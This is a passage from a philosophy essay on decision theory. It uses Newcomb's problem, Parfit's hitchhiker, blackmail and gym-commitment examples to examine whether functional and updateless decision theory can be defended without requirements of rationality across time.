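The agent that always takes both does at least as well whether box B is full or empty, yet it is far poorer on average, because it nearly always finds box B empty. Similarly, a hospital can save a larger share of both its mild and its severe cases than a rival does, but a smaller share of its patients overall, if a larger share of its patients are severe cases. A patient who knows how ill she is should look at the figures for cases like hers. A defender of FDT will object that patients don't decide how ill they are, whereas Fiona's output determines whether she finds box B full. But she has already found it full, and only premise 3 requires her to choose by the average.

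Schwarz uses both kinds of score in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Someone who already faces a blackmailer does much better by following CDT, but agents known to follow FDT face fewer blackmailers. Schwarz agrees that it can make sense to count this advantage if the question is which decision rule an engineer should install in an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. Even then, the engineer would be wise to avoid FDT if somebody punishes agents who use it.

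The engineer can also choose what the agent wants. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A clone who cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own never does worse by staying silent, so she no longer has a reason under CDT to confess. A CDT agent who would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit to her will refuse to pay. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares about other people. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. If he is right, lifetime success may be a better argument for giving an agent certain desires than for giving it a new decision theory.

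In a later comment, Schwarz conceded that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He prefers a test that compares the theories' results in a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agents came to face them. CDT generally does better on that test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right test.

MacAskill finds many versions of the success claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, including utility on average over time, utility in expectation and utility in practice. The most common, as he reads it, is about which theory would give an agent the most utility over its lifetime. That makes FDT a proposal about which decision procedure to follow, while CDT and EDT are criteria for which acts are right. The two can differ, as in chess, where the criterion for winning is checkmate but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose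 to one who follows sound rules about openings and the value of pieces. The best procedure also depends on the world. If people burn followers of FDT at the stake, a parent should hope their daughter follows anything else. The best procedure also wouldn't be any of the standard theories, since nobody has time for the calculations, and MacAskill himself nearly always relies on rough rules of thumb.

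His alternative is to assess everything separately by its expected utility. The right act is the one with the highest expected utility, and the right character is the one with the highest expected utility, even if someone with that character will sometimes act wrongly. This accounts for the advantages of being a payer without giving the man at the cash machine a reason to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. This excludes problems where a predictor rewards people for following the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. They concede that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Fiona does will always punish Fiona, even though it responds only to behaviour. Schwarz objects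 that supporters of CDT will call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in box B, which the agent can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about the principle that an agent should never choose a dominated act, one that does no better than an alternative in any circumstances and worse in some. They say that dominance can't decide between theories because every theory has its own notion of it. By the same reasoning, fairness can't decide between theories either.

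In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski offers a more precise measure. UDT gets the most utility in the sense that it gets the highest expected value according to its own prior, the probabilities it starts with. This measure is ex ante by definition, so someone who doubts premise 3 has no reason to use it when judging a later choice.

DiGiovanni agrees that an agent might reasonably convince itself of updatelessness beforehand. Time-slice rationality is a standard for judging choices, and an agent may do better by that standard if it believes in a different one. But this only shows that the earlier self was right to adopt the belief. In Parfit's example, a man rationally takes a drug that makes him irrational so that he can defeat a robber, but his actions under its influence are still irrational.

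*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* openly bases the requirement on an earlier self. Its author, Elias Schmied, invites readers to make a "great commitment" now, always to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. A hitchhiker who has made this commitment would like to keep the $1,000 but finds that he can't, out of something like loyalty to his past self. If the commitment takes hold, a time-slice theorist can cite his present attachment to it to explain why he pays. But the synchronic defence is also meant to give a reason to pay to someone who never made the commitment and so lacks that attachment. Schmied thinks the reframing ultimately fails. When a commenter suggested that the rational algorithm to choose needn't output the rational act, Schmied replied that supporters of FDT and UDT claim the act itself is correct, and he agreed with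 them.

An appeal to an earlier self also fails when there never was a suitable one. DiGiovanni points out that people use updatelessness to settle questions about which observer one is, even when no one who could have wanted to bind the agent existed beforehand. A suitable earlier self is also missing in a counterfactual mugging that depends on a mathematical fact the agent can't remember not knowing. A defender has to either restrict premise 3 to agents with the right kind of past, which would make the premise depend on the past, or find another source for the probabilities.

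### Whose probabilities the agent uses

Under premise 3, the man at the cash machine compares his options using probabilities that still leave him some chance of dying in the desert. He might use the probabilities he actually held in the desert. Mechanical blackmail shows the problem with this. In that case, a victim should refuse if the blackmailer's error rate is below 0.1% and pay if it is above. Suppose two victims have each received the letter. A week ago, one thought the error rate was 0.09% and the other thought it was 0.11%, but both have since forgotten, and their present minds are identical. If each must use the probabilities he once held, one should refuse and the other should pay, so this is a requirement across time. Remembering the figures wouldn't help, because under Impartiality a remembered opinion counts for no more than a stranger's.

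Hedden's account of belief suggests a better source. Conditionalization, the usual rule for changing one's beliefs, requires that after learning *E*, an agent's new credence in a hypothesis *H* equal its old credence in *H* given *E*. This rule is diachronic because it refers to what the agent believed before. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden replaces it with a synchronic rule about what degrees of belief an agent ought to have given its current evidence. Such a rule is often written using an ur-prior, a function that measures how strongly any body of evidence supports any hypothesis. Let *Cr* be the agent's credences, *P*ᵤᵣ the ur-prior and *E*ₜ all the evidence the agent has at time *t*. Conditionalization is on the left and the synchronic rule on the right.

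$$Cr_{\text{new}}(H)=Cr_{\text{old}}(H\mid E) \qquad\qquad Cr_t(H)=P_{\text{ur}}(H\mid E_t)$$

An agent can follow the right-hand rule without knowing anything about its earlier beliefs. It can also ask what a smaller body of evidence supports. For example, the man in the city can work out what someone with only the evidence from the desert ought to expect, just as a historian can work out what a general's reports gave him reason to expect before a battle. The answer doesn't depend on what anyone in the desert believed. If the two blackmail victims use this standard, they get the same error rate and the same advice.

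But the synchronic rule also tells the man to believe what all of his present evidence supports. That evidence includes the city around him, so he should be certain that he is safe. Hedden similarly replaces Reflection, the principle that people should defer to the beliefs they expect to have later, with the principle that they should defer to anyone they take to be an expert. In the desert, the man could treat his later self as an expert on whether the driver would rescue him, since his later self would have seen what she did. In the city, he has no comparable reason to defer to his earlier self, who knew less.

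A defender can answer that this rule covers only beliefs. The man now believes he is safe, but when he compares his options, he still weights the outcomes by how probable the evidence made them before his rescue. Yudkowsky and Soares draw this distinction when they separate Fiona's beliefs from her scratch paper. The reply is consistent and avoids a requirement across time, because the weights come from a standard of evidence and not from an earlier self.

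The weights still need a justification. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden discusses a sense of "ought" that depends on what a person believes about the world. If your friend has a headache and you justifiably believe some pills are painkillers, you ought to hand them over, even if they are really rat poison. One purpose of this "ought" is to guide people who are uncertain about the world, so it uses the uncertainty they actually have. The man at the cash machine isn't uncertain about his rescue. His choice weights could instead measure how much he cares about each possibility, including those he knows didn't happen. Time-slice rationality allows him to care about them but doesn't require it, so he would have a reason to pay only if he had this unusual aim.

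The defender must also decide how much evidence to set aside. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an unfair problem in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to people she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In a version adapted to the transparent problem, there are two equally likely worlds before any evidence comes in. One contains the usual predictor and the other contains only the mind reader, and each of them is 99% accurate. Being an agent that leaves the $1,000 is better by $979,010 in the predictor's world, while being an agent that takes both is better by $980,000 in the mind reader's world. Taking both is therefore better by $495 on average.

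Fiona now faces two full boxes and knows that the mind reader doesn't exist. She leaves the $1,000 if she sets aside only what she has seen in the boxes, but takes it if she sets aside everything she has ever learned. Premise 3 doesn't specify how much she should set aside. The obvious answer is everything she has learned since just before the prediction, because that was the last time a commitment would have helped, but this is an ex ante reason. Demski would take the probabilities from the arrangement that puts agents into the problem, which works when an author has described that arrangement. But a person who meets a predictor in ordinary life has to decide for herself which facts belong to the arrangement and which are observations made within it.

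There may not even be a single correct ur-prior. *A Reply to the Synchronist* (Podgorski 2016) notes that Hedden relies on Uniqueness, the claim that a given body of evidence makes only one set of attitudes rational, to explain why rational people's beliefs stay fairly stable. Podgorski considers Uniqueness highly controversial. If it is false, an agent might use one permissible standard today and another tomorrow without breaking any synchronic requirement. This could also make the predictor wrong, because FDT's decision function takes the agent's probabilities as an input. If the agent has changed its standard since the predictor examined it, she computed the output for a different input.

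### Whether the algorithm has stayed the same

A function always returns the same output for the same input, but a person may stop running that function. Suppose the driver extracted the man's algorithm in the desert and ran it on the input "safe in the city", and that during the drive he listened to a lecture on CDT and found it convincing. If the driver didn't foresee this, she learned what his old algorithm returns, and the output of his new one has no bearing on whether she rescued him. If she did foresee it, she modelled a longer process that included his response to the lecture, and her prediction may still depend on what he concludes now.

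The synchronic defence can treat this persistence as a question of fact. The man needs a present belief about whether the driver's model still fits him, but nothing requires him to have stayed the same. Nor does he have to be sure. Let *s* be his probability that he still runs the algorithm she examined. If he does, paying is better by $979,010, using the figures from the desert. If he doesn't, paying costs him at most $1,000. So he should certainly pay when

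$$979{,}010\,s>1{,}000\,(1-s)$$

that is, when *s* is above about 0.1%.

A change of algorithm also shows how this defence differs from resolute choice. If the man planned to pay and the lecture then changed his algorithm in a way the driver didn't foresee, resolute choice gives him a reason to pay and subjunctive dependence doesn't. If he never made a plan and his algorithm is unchanged, only subjunctive dependence gives him a reason. A defender who says that the man should still pay after converting to CDT, or that he was wrong to change his mind in the car, has added a requirement across time.

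Yudkowsky and Soares's gym example involves an agent's future selves. Getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to the agent and takes a few dozen visits, but skipping a visit is worth $1,000. Carl always skips, because he doesn't think going today is necessary or sufficient to make his future selves go. Fiona goes, because she expects next week's choice to match today's. Suppose getting fit takes 40 visits. If all her choices match today's, going is worth $1,000,000 and skipping is worth $40,000. If today's choice has no bearing on the rest and she won't get fit either way, going costs her $1,000. She should go if the probability that her choices match is above about 0.1%.

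The example is less favourable to FDT than it looks. If there are exactly 40 weeks for the 40 visits, Carl will go too, provided he expects his future selves to be rational and to want what he wants now. If he has made 39 visits by the last week, one more earns him the $1,000,000, so he will certainly make it. Knowing this, he will make the 39th, and so on back to the first. Carl has a problem when he can make up a missed visit later, because every week he can plan to start the next week.

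Fiona's reasoning doesn't require her to be consistent over time. She predicts next week's choice as she might predict the choice of a stranger who thinks as she does. If she goes this week and skips next week, her prediction will have been wrong, but she won't have broken a rule. The prediction may well be wrong, since plenty of people who go to the gym in January have stopped by March. An agent who knows she is prone to stopping should lower her probability that the two choices will match, but with stakes this unequal she should usually still go.

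DiGiovanni suspects that people overestimate what their intentions achieve. Intending to leave the $1,000 doesn't bind the later self to leave it, any more than declaring support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it. Everyday intentions often work because they change what the later self wants. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret would feel guilty telling it. DiGiovanni struggles to imagine that similar preparation for the transparent Newcomb problem would make taking both full boxes feel worse. Schmied is more hopeful, citing people who get up early because they told themselves to the night before.

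The difference matters to a hitchhiker whose driver runs his algorithm. He may resolve in the desert to pay and feel sincere about it, but if the resolution hasn't changed what he would do in the city, the driver will find that his algorithm returns "keep the money" and leave him behind. For the same reason, when he estimates *s* at the cash machine, he should rely more on how he has behaved in similar situations than on how firmly he remembers resolving.

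### Rules for reasoning and stories about oneself

Some philosophers think that rationality includes requirements across time. Hlobil (2015) argues in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality* that there must be such requirements because there are norms that govern reasoning. Podgorski develops a similar view and compares Hedden's argument to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. An arrow can move over a period of time even though it doesn't move at any single instant. Similarly, the way a person reasons over a minute can be rational or irrational, even if what she ought to believe at each instant depends only on her mental state at that instant. When a policeman shouts "Don't move!", people can disobey him over the course of a second but not at a single instant.

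One of Podgorski's examples concerns Minnie, who loves to disappoint her friends. She breaks all her promises except those she makes on the thirteenth of the month, because she thinks breaking those would bring a curse. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to your birthday party. You begin to form the belief that she will come, but you forget the date just as you finish forming it. Your remaining evidence suggests that she won't come. Podgorski thinks it is still rational to form the belief that she will, because you formed it in response to good evidence and have had no time to respond to losing that evidence.

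A defender of updateless choice might welcome norms of this kind. Running a decision algorithm takes time, so an agent that returns an output isn't strictly momentary. If the man at the cash machine deliberates for ten seconds, a norm of good reasoning could apply to the whole ten seconds. But it wouldn't commit him to what he thought in the desert. You had no time to respond to forgetting the date, whereas he has had the whole drive to take in that he is safe. Under conditionalization, the best-known diachronic norm, he should also update on that fact. A diachronic norm that favoured paying would have to be about keeping to plans or policies, and the defender would again be relying on resolute choice.

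Doody explains much of the apparent irrationality of choices over time by people's desire to tell a flattering and believable story about themselves, and supports this with two imagined game shows. In the first, box A holds a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You put a $50 voucher in box B because you expect to choose the beach, then come to prefer skiing and take box A without the voucher. In the second, a die has determined which box holds which of two holidays. You put the voucher in the box that has a five-in-six chance of holding your favourite, learn that your favourite is in the other box, and take that one. You lose $50 both times, but only the first loss seems irrational. According to Doody, this is because you could have hidden your change of mind in the first show by taking box B, but couldn't have hidden your bad luck in the second.

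This could also help explain why many people would pay the driver and yet take both transparent boxes. A man who promises $1,000 to someone for saving his life and then keeps the money will find it hard to tell a flattering story about himself. Someone who takes both boxes has broken no promise and has an extra $1,000. If this is why the hitchhiker seems obliged to pay, the intuition reflects an ordinary desire he could have at the cash machine, and it gives little support to subjunctive dependence or to a norm about keeping to plans. The agents in these decision problems usually care only about money, so they lack this desire. Doody accepts that such agents can still seem irrational when their choices over time don't fit together, but he doesn't fully trust people's intuitions about them.
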